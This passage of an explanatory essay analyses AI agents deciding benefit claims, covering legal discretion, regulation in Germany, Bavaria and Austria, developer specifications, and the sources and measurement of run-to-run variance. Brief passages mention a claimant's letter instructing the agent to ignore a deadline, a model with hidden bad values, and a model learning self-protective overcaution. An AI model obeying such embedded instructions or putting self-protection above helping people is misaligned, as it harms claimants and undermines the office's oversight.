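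In a standard version of the model, the right answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent knows the right answer exactly, while the principal knows only the range. The agent always wants a decision that is higher than the right answer by b. If 1 stands for 100 days and b is 0.3, the agent wants to give every claimant 30 days too many.

With full discretion, every decision is 0.3 too high, so the expected loss is 0.3² = 0.090. (Allowances above 100 days are possible here.) Full discretion is therefore slightly worse than allowing no discretion and fixing every decision at 0.5. The expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the variance of a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

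A cap at 0.7 is better than either. A claimant who deserves 20 days gets 50. One who deserves 40 gets 70, and so does everybody who deserves more, including the unlucky person who deserves 95. When the right answer is below 1 − 2b = 0.4, the cap makes no difference and the decision is too high by b. Above that point the decision stays at 0.7, and the error runs evenly from 0.3 too high to 0.3 too low. Adding the two parts gives

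b² × (1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

which for b = 0.3 is 0.090 − 0.036 = 0.054.

The best cap is 1 − b. A cap acts as a fixed decision for all the cases in which the agent reaches it, and the best fixed decision for a group of cases is the average of their right answers. With a cap at c, the agent reaches it whenever the right answer is above c − b. The right answers from c − b to 1 average (1 + c − b) / 2, which equals c when c = 1 − b.

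| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with fixed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the cap makes little difference. At b = 0.5, the agent wants at least 0.5 in every case, so it always chooses the cap, and the office does no better than with a fixed decision. At biases between these, limited latitude can be worthwhile even where full discretion would be a mistake.

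Several of these assumptions may fail for a learned agent. Holmström's agent knows the right answer, while a language model may have misread the file. A cap at 70 days would catch a misreading that led to an allowance of 95 days but not one that led to 10. The bias may also vary from claim to claim. A model that gave fluent writers 20 days too many and clumsy writers 20 days too few could have an average bias of zero, and an office that looked only at the average would conclude it needed no cap.

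Holmström's agent also reacts predictably to the cap, by choosing the permitted decision closest to the one it wants. A language model whose prompt mentions a maximum of 70 days might start treating 70 as normal, or might occasionally exceed it. The office could avoid both problems by leaving the cap out of the prompt and having ordinary software reduce any larger allowance to 70.

The office could correct a consistent bias more easily in a model than in a human officer. An officer who knew that a supervisor would subtract 30 days from every allowance could add 60. A model given no information about the correction would have no basis for compensating, so the office could measure its bias on test claims and subtract it. This would be better than a cap as long as the bias stayed constant. The office would need to measure the bias again for each new version, and the correction could fail if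 developers trained the model on the corrected decisions, since it might then learn to grant longer allowances.

### What rules and standards cost

The discussion so far has ignored the cost of writing and applying rules. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow treated the choice between the two largely as a question of when to pay for working out what the law requires. Lawmakers pay for a rule once, in advance. With a standard, the people who apply it pay in each case, as do the people who must predict how it will apply to them. Rules therefore cost less overall when similar cases are frequent, and standards cost less when cases are rare or unlike one another.

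Suppose writing a good rule about hospital stays costs $20,000 in staff time. Judging a claim under "good cause" costs $25 of an officer's time, and applying the rule would cost $5. The rule recovers its cost after 20,000 / (25 − 5) = 1,000 claims. If an agent can judge a claim for $0.50 and apply the rule for $0.10, recovering the cost takes 50,000 claims. Cheaper judgement therefore makes standards more attractive relative to rules, at least for the office's own budget.

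It does much less for the claimant. Someone who has just left hospital can look up a rule and see whether filing is still worth the trouble, but under a standard she has to guess or get advice. The office could let her put her case to the agent before she files, but the answer would help her only if the agent gave the same one when it decided the claim.

Kaplow also insisted that rules needn't be simple. An office could write a long table of illnesses and allowances, or it could apply "good cause" by asking only whether the claimant was ill. So V depends on how much detail the office is willing to write. If such a table cut V from 36 to 20, the agent with a loss of 25 would no longer be worth using on those claims. The table would be worth writing for common illnesses but probably not for rare ones.

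In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, wrote that he thought many officials had far more discretion than their work required. He wanted to remove the unnecessary part while keeping what individual cases needed. By *confining* discretion, he meant setting its outer limits, as Holmström's cap does. *Structuring* it means guiding the choice inside those limits, for instance with published policies, earlier decisions and a duty to give reasons. *Checking* it means having somebody else review the result. For example, an office could cap allowances at 70 days, tell the agent which facts count, and have an officer read the refusals.

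Davis also wanted agencies to make rules earlier than they usually did. When they didn't yet know enough to state a general rule, he suggested they publish their answers to hypothetical cases. The Social Security Administration does something close to this with its nine examples of good cause. An office that has decided a thousand hospital claims and still gives its agent only the phrase "good cause" has probably kept latitude it no longer needs.

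### Germany's line between automation and discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG), in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Authorities have made little use of it. *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026), gives motor vehicle registration and broadcasting-fee notices as the main practical examples.

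The two categories excluded by § 35a are narrower than latitude. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is room to judge whether a condition is met, with only limited review by the courts. "Good cause" would probably be what German lawyers call an indeterminate legal concept, a vague term that a court can normally interpret for itself. Two careful officers could disagree about the hospital claim, but in law one of them would be wrong, so the wording of § 35a wouldn't clearly bar a machine from deciding it.

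Some German scholars want to extend the exclusion to vague terms that are hard to apply. They argue that machines struggle with these terms because they are vague, and that this has little to do with how closely a court reviews the result. They seem right about the machines, but Ludwigs and Velling (2023) object in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that neither the statute's text nor its drafting history supports this extension, and that objection seems right too.

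The parliamentary finance committee proposed § 35a on the grounds that exercising discretion and assessing an individual case both require a human act of will. Ludwigs and Velling think this reflects a belief that automatic systems cannot, at least so far, do justice to individual cases. That belief can be tested, and measuring b² + s² is one rough way to do so. But if discretion requires a human will by definition, no measurement of an agent's errors could justify giving the agent discretion.

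Commentators also disagree about automation in cases where the law grants discretion but only one decision would be lawful. Ludwigs and Velling would allow it if that decision follows from administrative guidelines or other general grounds, but not if it follows from the particular circumstances of one person's case. An authority can thus automate more decisions by first writing guidelines that leave it no discretion, as Davis might have advised. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that if an authority automates a decision that still requires discretion, the decision is unlawful and may even be void.

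A German benefits office would come under a different provision, § 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Ludwigs and Velling think there is such a reason when a vague term is hard to apply. The office must also consider any relevant facts the claimant provides that the automatic procedure would miss. A claim that was 12 days late could therefore be processed without an official, but the letter about the hospital would probably go to one.

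Bavaria is loosening this limit. Its Digital Act of 2022 omitted the restrictions in § 35a, and the state parliament has since voted to let AI make discretionary decisions, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a newspaper on Bavarian politics. The minister responsible, Florian Herrmann, named subsidies, procurement and simple building permits as sensible places to start. A Social Democrat in the debate predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely shift the bureaucracy to the courts.

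The federal interior ministry has drafted a similar change to the VwVfG itself. According to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, each authority could decide whether to automate fully, unless there was a reason for an official to handle the case. Such reasons would include complex balancing decisions and a claimant's reasoned request for a closer look. The cabinet is due to decide on the draft on 2 December 2026.

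Austria went further on 23 September 2026, when its lower house voted to let authorities issue written decisions without human approval, using either fixed rules or AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The law also covers cases with discretion or a margin of assessment, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*. Anyone affected has two weeks to object, without having to give reasons, and an objection cancels the decision retroactively. The government gave modest examples, such as fee notices and general subsidies. The Austrian fundamental-rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that people must keep final responsibility for the state's decisions.

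### The objection from legitimacy

Even if an agent makes smaller errors than officials do, it might still be wrong to let it decide. Pruss and Allen (2025) make this kind of argument about American judges in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. They criticize a proposal from Judge Kevin Newsom, who in 2024 had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He suggested that judges might consult language models about what words ordinarily mean. Supporters hope this will leave less room for a judge's personal preferences. Two of them, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, used Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park and asked GPT to estimate how many survey participants would call a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle. With the right prompt, its estimates came close to the results of a real survey.

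Pruss and Allen answer first that this moves discretion without removing it. Somebody still has to choose the model, word the question and decide how much context to include, and the developer has made many earlier choices that the judge can't see. They expect judges to shop around for a convenient model, as critics say judges already do with dictionaries. They grant that decisions might become more consistent if every judge used the same model and prompt. But the remaining bias would come from the developer and the training data and be harder to notice.

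Pruss and Allen's objection about legitimacy would stand even if the model were a perfect guide to what ordinary people think. Its answer would then amount to an opinion poll, and American judges have a constitutional duty to decide the case themselves. They point out that a coin toss would also remove the judge's bias, but nobody would call it judging. They therefore tolerate a model's output as flawed evidence of what "vehicle" means, but would never let a model decide whether a parent with a pushchair had broken the park's rule.

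Newsom replies that he never proposed handing over the decision. He wants models to be one tool among several and rejects applying their answers mechanically. That would meet the objection if people reliably judged the tool's answers for themselves. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials who are shown an algorithm's recommendation may simply accept it and stop using the discretion the law gives them. The European Court of Justice dealt with a commercial version of this problem in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it largely determines whether a bank refuses credit. By the same reasoning, an officer who signs whatever the agent drafts adds little legitimacy to it.

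In the older German debate on automation, one reply was that a competent official decided to hand the procedure over to the machine, so the result can still be traced to the authority's will. Ludwigs and Velling find this convincing. It works well for the 30-day count, because the official who approved the program knew what it would do. But when a system judges "good cause", the official approves it without knowing how it will weigh a hospital stay against missing papers, so the link to anyone's will is much weaker.

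Herrmann defended the Bavarian law by saying that people aren't infallible either and that courts overturn some of their decisions. Both points are true, and they answer anyone who compares the agent with an ideal official, but not Pruss and Allen, who never claimed that judges make fewer mistakes.

Their objection seems weaker outside the courts. A benefits officer's authority comes from a statute, and the legislature can change who does the work, as Austria's is doing. But legislatures could also authorise coin tosses, so authority can't be all that matters. A coin toss would not give the woman from the hospital a reason that somebody has to defend. Austria's right to object partly makes up for this, since it lets her cancel the decision without showing what was wrong with it. But it only helps people who object in time, and she has already missed one deadline because she was ill.

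### What two developers fix and what they leave open

Companies that develop general-purpose models face the same trade-off, but they know far less about which cases will come up. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave, and it relies mainly on the models' judgement. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a fixed order of authority.

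| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | Seven absolute prohibitions, such as serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties | Root-level rules that nobody can override in a conversation, and a ranking of whose instructions prevail |
| What others can change | Default behaviours, within Anthropic's limits | Defaults below root level, by whoever has enough authority |
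| If fixed rules seem to collide | Refusing always satisfies all seven | The model should default to inaction |
| What is left to judgement | Most other decisions, with safety and ethics generally ahead of helpfulness | What an instruction means and what its author intended |

Anthropic's explanation of its choice resembles the loss comparison. Rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they can't cover every situation and do harm when followed rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. The company therefore prefers a firm rule when errors would be very harmful, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when not having a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model.

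The formula doesn't account for manipulation because it holds the agent's bias, b, constant. If claimants learn that mentioning a hospital earns ten extra days, more letters will mention hospitals, and the bias will grow without any change to the model. Under a rule that only counts days, claimants gain nothing by rewriting the letter.

Anthropic is also wary of narrow rules because of what else a model might learn from them, a concern that wouldn't occur to staff at a benefits office. A model trained to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put protecting itself above helping people. If this hypothesis about how training generalises is right, a rule can cause errors in cases it doesn't cover.

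Even the seven prohibitions leave the model some discretion. Anthropic intends them for flagrant cases, where the model knows it would be doing something prohibited or thinks it quite likely. In less certain cases, the model relies on its overall judgement. This keeps the prohibitions from applying to every chemistry question, but in practice the model still has to decide which cases are flagrant.

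OpenAI gives its models less room to act on moral views of their own. The Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI's root rules down through system, developer and user instructions to guidelines, and it bars the model from pursuing goals that don't follow from them, including enforcing the law or morality on its own initiative. The ranking settles many conflicts between a developer and a user, but when the conflict is within a single instruction, the model has to consider the instruction's purpose. OpenAI also supplies examples of good and bad responses, which guide the model somewhat as precedents guide a court.

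For now, Anthropic ranks not undermining human oversight above even the model's ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. Holmström's principal knows the agent's bias b and can set the cap accordingly. But a developer that doesn't know the size or direction of its model's bias has a better case for keeping the power to correct the model than for working out an exact limit.

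Under both documents, the office's instruction carries authority and the woman's letter is information to assess, so if the letter told the agent to ignore the deadline, the agent should not treat that as a command. Neither document settles the hospital claim, so the model should then try to work out what the office meant by "good cause". If the office has never decided that, the model has to choose a meaning itself, and it may choose a different one on the next run.

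## Why the same system decides the same case differently

Two runs on the hospital claim can end differently even when the letter and the instruction are identical. The most obvious cause is the random draw, which an operator can sometimes switch off. The computer's arithmetic, the tools around the model and unannounced updates can also change the outcome, as can a seemingly minor rewording of the instruction or chance differences in training.

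### Sampling and temperature

A language model first computes a raw score, z, for every possible next token. The software then divides the scores by a setting called *temperature*, T, and turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + …]

With only two options, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose the agent's odds of refusing the hospital claim are 7 to 3 at temperature 1, as in the earlier example. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 7² to 3², or 49 to 9, so the agent refuses 84% of the time. At temperature 2, they become √7 to √3, and the agent refuses 60% of the time.

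| Temperature | Refuse | Accept | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually handles this setting separately, by always picking the token with the highest score (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

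The model's raw scores are unchanged in the bottom row, so the consistent decisions there don't show that it is certain. Claims with odds of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 in favour of refusal would both be refused every time, and an office that saw only the decisions couldn't tell which was the close call. Messing (2026) adds, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, that when a model reasons at length, temperature 0 can lock in an early choice that leads to a different decision from the one most sampled runs would reach. Say the agent's reasoning opens with the dates in 40% of sampled runs, with the illness in 30% and with the missing pay records in 30%. If it accepts in 10% of the runs that open with the dates and 90% of the runs that open either other way, it accepts in 0.04 + 0.27 + 0.27 = 58% of all runs. At temperature 0 it would open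 with the dates every time and would normally refuse.

An office can see the uncertainty directly if the provider reveals the model's probabilities. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) tried this in a simulation of shoppers deciding whether to buy Pampers. Over 1,000 runs at temperature 1, the probabilities gave almost the same average market share as the model's sampled choices, with much less spread. This should work best when the model writes its verdict first, because after a page of reasoning, the probability of "refuse" depends on the reasoning written in that run.

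Another option is to keep the temperature and make the draws repeatable by fixing the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its pseudorandom draws. In a test of the serving method *CoRun* (2026), three models each answered 32 prompts at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, first one prompt at a time and then all together. Every answer matched, although none was longer than eight tokens. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that fixing the seed is brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

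Some current services no longer offer the temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore it, according to OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers' models. An office that asks either model for temperature 0 therefore gets a normal answer and no warning. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library for calling models. Where the setting exists but the office leaves it out, the provider's default applies. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns that defaults differ between providers and may change over time.

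*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some idea of how much of the variation comes from sampling. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose the better of two answers to 29 questions. At temperature 1, with 50 runs per question, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that model's most common verdict on the question. At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Most questions were fairly stable at temperature 1, with medians of 4% and 6%, but eight of the 29 exceeded 20% for each model. The study is small, and some of the differences may come from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. However, other researchers have found variation at temperature 0 with identical prompts.

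### Arithmetic that depends on the server's load

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Adding them in a different order can slightly shift the model's scores for possible next tokens, which is enough to change the choice between two nearly tied tokens.

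*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the same input can produce different outputs because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the results. Whether someone gets a benefit could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. The paper rejects the common explanation that results vary because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the same multiplication was repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, it gave exactly the same result each time.

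The lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Even these routines can give different results on different types of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out, so two branches of the office with different hardware might still decide the same case differently.

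Repeated runs of a model can produce different text without contradicting each other. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, checked whether final answers change too. They ran four small models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the percentage of heads in 30 independent coin tosses would have about the same standard deviation. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only one point.

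Many individual answers can change even when the average stays steady. On those 500 problems, more than 90% of the model's written answers diverged at some point when the set-up changed. These runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. With 32-bit numbers, 2.2% diverged, but the calculations took twice the time and memory.

Close calls are the most likely to change between runs. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that such shifts are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The decision on a claim that is only 12 days late will probably stay the same if the model is nearly certain about it, but the decision on the hospital claim, at 0.7,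 could change.

### Wording and format

Rewording the prompt changes the probabilities, so running the same wording a hundred times and averaging won't reveal the effect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of the prompts, such as the separators, spacing and capital letters, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points. The largest difference came from Llama-2-13B, a model now several generations old.

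More recent averages are much steadier. Messing tried four prompt variants on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. But the average can differ by only 1.4 points even when many answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Yagubyan replaced the prompt with an equivalent one, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases, though there were only 20 cases (ten questions for each of two models) and some may have been near-ties.

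*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for an explanation in attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When the researchers translated the output of certain heads into words, the words described the task. For a prompt asking for the antonym of "push", they included "opposite" and "reverse". On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples of it.

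Among prompts for the same task, successful ones activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly. When activation was weak, another tendency of the model could determine the answer. For example, when asked which company produces the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model sometimes gave the film's title, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of "Dodge". To test whether weak activation caused such failures, the researchers took the heads' average activity under successful prompts, scaled it up and inserted it into runs with prompts that had failed. This fixed some of the failures.

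The study's main results come from an 8-billion-parameter model and simple tasks with a known answer, so they may not carry over to a judgement about good cause. They do suggest that an office could check whether the wording of its rule affects decisions. "Refuse late claims unless there was good cause" might give the model a stronger signal to refuse than to look for a cause, and "accept late claims if there was good cause" might do the opposite. The claimant's letter is also part of the prompt, and the office cannot control its wording.

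### Tools, memory and early steps

Many agents gather evidence beyond the file they are given. The office's agent might look up the woman's hospital stay, search her employer's records or write to her for papers. Hydari and Iqbal describe this process as a loop in which the model writes something, the surrounding software turns it into an action, a tool returns a result, and the model continues from that result. If one run starts with the hospital database and another starts by asking the woman for papers, they will soon have different evidence.

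A single differing token can lead two runs of the same system on the same case to different decisions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs typically diverged within their first few tokens, though considerably later at temperature 0. In one programming task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They then diverged and made different first tool calls, and only one solved the task.

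Agents are less consistent when the task is ambiguous. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a test of six models, ambiguity affected consistency more than the choice of model did, and 60% of first divergences between runs came within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks, found that longer runs took more varied paths. Longer runs have more chances to diverge, but an agent that is already unsure may also backtrack and take more steps, so length isn't necessarily the cause.

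Tools can change the outcome even if the model's own part is repeatable, as *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes. If the hospital uploads the woman's discharge record on Tuesday, Wednesday's run should differ from Monday's. If the database timed out on Monday and the agent treated the missing reply as a missing record, the difference is unwanted. A fixed seed can't prevent either difference. To repeat a decision exactly, the office would have to save what the tools returned and give the agent the same results again.

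An agent that works through a day's claims in one long conversation also has the earlier claims in its context. It may judge the hospital claim differently after five flimsy excuses than after five real emergencies. Starting a new conversation for each claim removes this influence, but also removes earlier decisions that could have served as precedents.

### Retrained twins

Suppose a system is trained twice, and each version decides 90 of 100 test claims correctly. The two versions may make the same ten mistakes, or each may make ten that the other doesn't, in which case they disagree on 20 claims. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on about 18. The test score is 90% in every case, so the office can't use it to tell which of these is true.

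Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named the underlying problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Training is *underspecified* when many different models fit the data and score equally well on the usual tests. Something arbitrary, such as the random starting point, then determines which model the developer gets. In one experiment, models that differed only in such an arbitrary choice performed alike on ordinary test images of the retina but quite differently on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

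In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how individual people are affected by *predictive multiplicity*, in which models with almost the same accuracy give conflicting predictions. They used data on American defendants to predict who would be arrested again, and compared the most accurate simple linear model with rivals at most 1% less accurate. One rival disagreed with it about more than 17% of the defendants. For 44%, at least one rival gave a different prediction. The researchers had searched for the rivals that disagreed most, so two models trained in the ordinary way might well differ less.

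Evidence on language models is thinner, presumably because training a large one twice is so expensive. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten random starts for each of five sizes. Training mostly went the same way, with a few outliers. That is reassuring about averages, but underspecified models can have the same average and still disagree on individual cases.

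Wang lists the training seed and the number of training steps among the possible sources of noise in a model's results. In one example, two models continued training from the same saved state, and one scored better on 500 programming tasks. The gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and rose to 3.5 when Wang averaged the answers over five consecutive saved states. Some answers must therefore have changed from one saved state to the next, but sampling probably caused part of the change, so the example can't show how much the extra training contributed.

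An office that uses one trained model won't see the effects of accidents in training as variation between runs. If such an accident made the model less likely to accept hospital letters as evidence, every run will have that tendency.

### Version changes behind the same name

A provider can also replace the model without changing its name, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists among the reasons outputs change when the user has changed nothing. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Those versions had dated names, so users could tell them apart. After a silent replacement, an office might notice only that it was suddenly refusing more claims.

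Some providers offer *snapshots*, model versions that are supposed to stay the same, often with a date in the name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the only one it lists is "gpt-6-astra". That name has no date or snapshot number, so users can't tell from it alone whether the model has changed.

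An office has more control if it runs a downloadable model on its own machines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), for example, describes serving software that removes the effect of batch size. The table compares this with renting a model from a provider.

| Cause | What an office can hold fixed with a rented model | What it can hold fixed on its own machines | What only the developer or provider can vary |
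|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature and seed, if the service accepts them | Temperature and seed | Which settings a rented model accepts |
| Arithmetic | Usually nothing | Batch handling, number format, type of GPU | The hardware and load behind a rented model |
| Wording | Its own instruction, but not the claimant's letter | The same | – |
| Tools and context | Saved tool results, a fresh start for each claim | The same | – |
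| Training | One trained model, as long as the version lasts | One trained model, indefinitely | The random start and data order of the original training |
| Version | A snapshot, if the provider offers one | The downloaded model | The content and timing of updates |

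## How variance is split into its sources

The random draw, the wording and the choice of model can all change a decision. To find out which matters most for its own claims, an office has to vary them deliberately and measure how much of the spread in the scores comes from each.

### Cases and runs

Suppose three kinds of late claim arrive equally often. The agent accepts the first kind with probability 0.9 and the second, hospital claims, with probability 0.3. It never accepts the third. Overall it accepts 40% of claims. If accepting counts as 1 and refusing as 0, the variance of its decisions is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

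Some of this variance comes from differences between the claims. Their acceptance probabilities differ from the average of 0.4 by 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, so the variance of those probabilities is (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.14. The rest comes from chance between runs on the same claim. For each claim, this variance is p(1 − p), which gives 0.09, 0.21 and 0, an average of 0.10. The two parts add up to the total variance of 0.24.

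By the *law of total variance*, the two parts always add up to the whole:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | case]) + E[Var(Y | case)]

Y is the decision, and E[Y | case] is its average over all runs on one case. The total variance of Y is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of those averages across cases, and the second is the average variance within a case. A decision's difference from the overall mean equals its case average's difference from the overall mean plus the decision's difference from its case average. Squaring this sum and averaging over all decisions gives the two terms plus a cross-product, which is zero because the differences from the case average themselves average zero within every case.

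In this example, chance between runs accounts for 0.10 / 0.24, or 42%, of the variance. Most of this chance variance comes from the hospital claim, which supplies 0.21 of the 0.30 that went into the average.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied the same law in *Brittlebench* to whether models answered test questions correctly, with prompt variants in place of runs. They ran each variant only once, so a changed answer could have come from the new wording or from chance. They therefore treat the second term as an upper limit on the effect of wording. Separating wording from chance requires a model with more than two sources of variance.

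### Adding models and prompts

In a *crossed* design, every model scores every case with every prompt variant. Each score is then a sum of effects:

score = overall mean + case + model + prompt + case × model + case × prompt + model × prompt + case × model × prompt + run

The × signs mark interactions, not multiplication. Each effect is a number of points above or below what the simpler effects would lead one to expect. The case effect is the distance between a claim's average, over all models, prompts and runs, and the overall mean. The model effect is a model's general generosity or strictness. ("Model" here means a different model, but an office could compare versions or retrained twins in the same way.)

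Suppose one model scores claims 5 points above average in general, but scores the hospital claim 12 points above the average for that claim. The other 7 points are an interaction between case and model, perhaps because this model gives unusual weight to illness. The run effect is the variation that remains when the case, model and prompt stay the same.

If the effects are random and uncorrelated, their variances add:

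σ²(score) = σ²(case) + σ²(model) + σ²(prompt) + σ²(case × model) + … + σ²(run)

Each term on the right is a *variance component*. The components describe a single call to a single model, so an office that averages several calls has to adjust them.

### Estimating the components by hand

A small example needs only cases and models. Two models each score three claims once, from 0 to 100, with the same prompt.

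| Claim | Model A | Model B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot the deadline | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Two weeks in hospital | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| House destroyed by fire | 80 | 94 | 87 |
| Mean | 60 | 70 | 65 |

The variance of the three claim means would overstate the case component, because a mean of only two scores still contains some noise. Analysts usually correct for this by calculating a *mean square* for each source and then subtracting the noise.

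For cases, the claim means differ from the overall mean of 65 by −20, −2 and 22, and the squares of these differences add up to 888. The mean square is this sum multiplied by the two scores per claim and divided by one less than the number of claims, which gives 888 × 2 / 2 = 888. For models, the means differ from 65 by −5 and 5, so the mean square is (25 + 25) × 3 / 1 = 150.

The remainder is the part of each score that the claim and model effects don't account for. Model A scores 5 points below the overall average of 65 and the hospital claim scores 2 points below it, so the predicted score for that pair is 65 − 5 − 2 = 58. The actual score is 60, so the remainder is 2. The six remainders are 0 and 0 for the first claim, 2 and −2 for the second, and −2 and 2 for the third. Their squares add up to 16, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 2 gives a mean square of 8.

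Robert Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the values that these mean squares would have on average over many repetitions of the study. The mean square for cases would equal the remainder plus the number of models times the case component. The one for models would equal the remainder plus the number of cases times the model component. Solving for the components gives

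case = (888 − 8) / 2 = 440

model = (150 − 8) / 3 = 47.3

remainder = 8

The total is 495.3, of which the claims account for 89%, the models for 10% and the remainder for 2%. These invented models agree closely on which claims are stronger, but one consistently gives higher scores.

### What the remainder contains

Model B scored the fire claim 14 points higher than model A did, but the hospital claim only 6 points higher. Model B may have a real tendency to score the fire claim higher, or the difference may be due to chance. One run per combination is not enough to tell which, so the remainder of 8 mixes the interaction with run noise.

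Repeating the runs separates run noise from the interaction. Suppose each score in the table was the average of two runs 4 points apart, such as 38 and 42 for the first. The sample variance of two such runs is (4 + 4) / 1 = 8, and averaging them halves it to 4. Run noise then accounts for 4 of the combined variance of 8 from noise and interaction, and the interaction accounts for the other 4.

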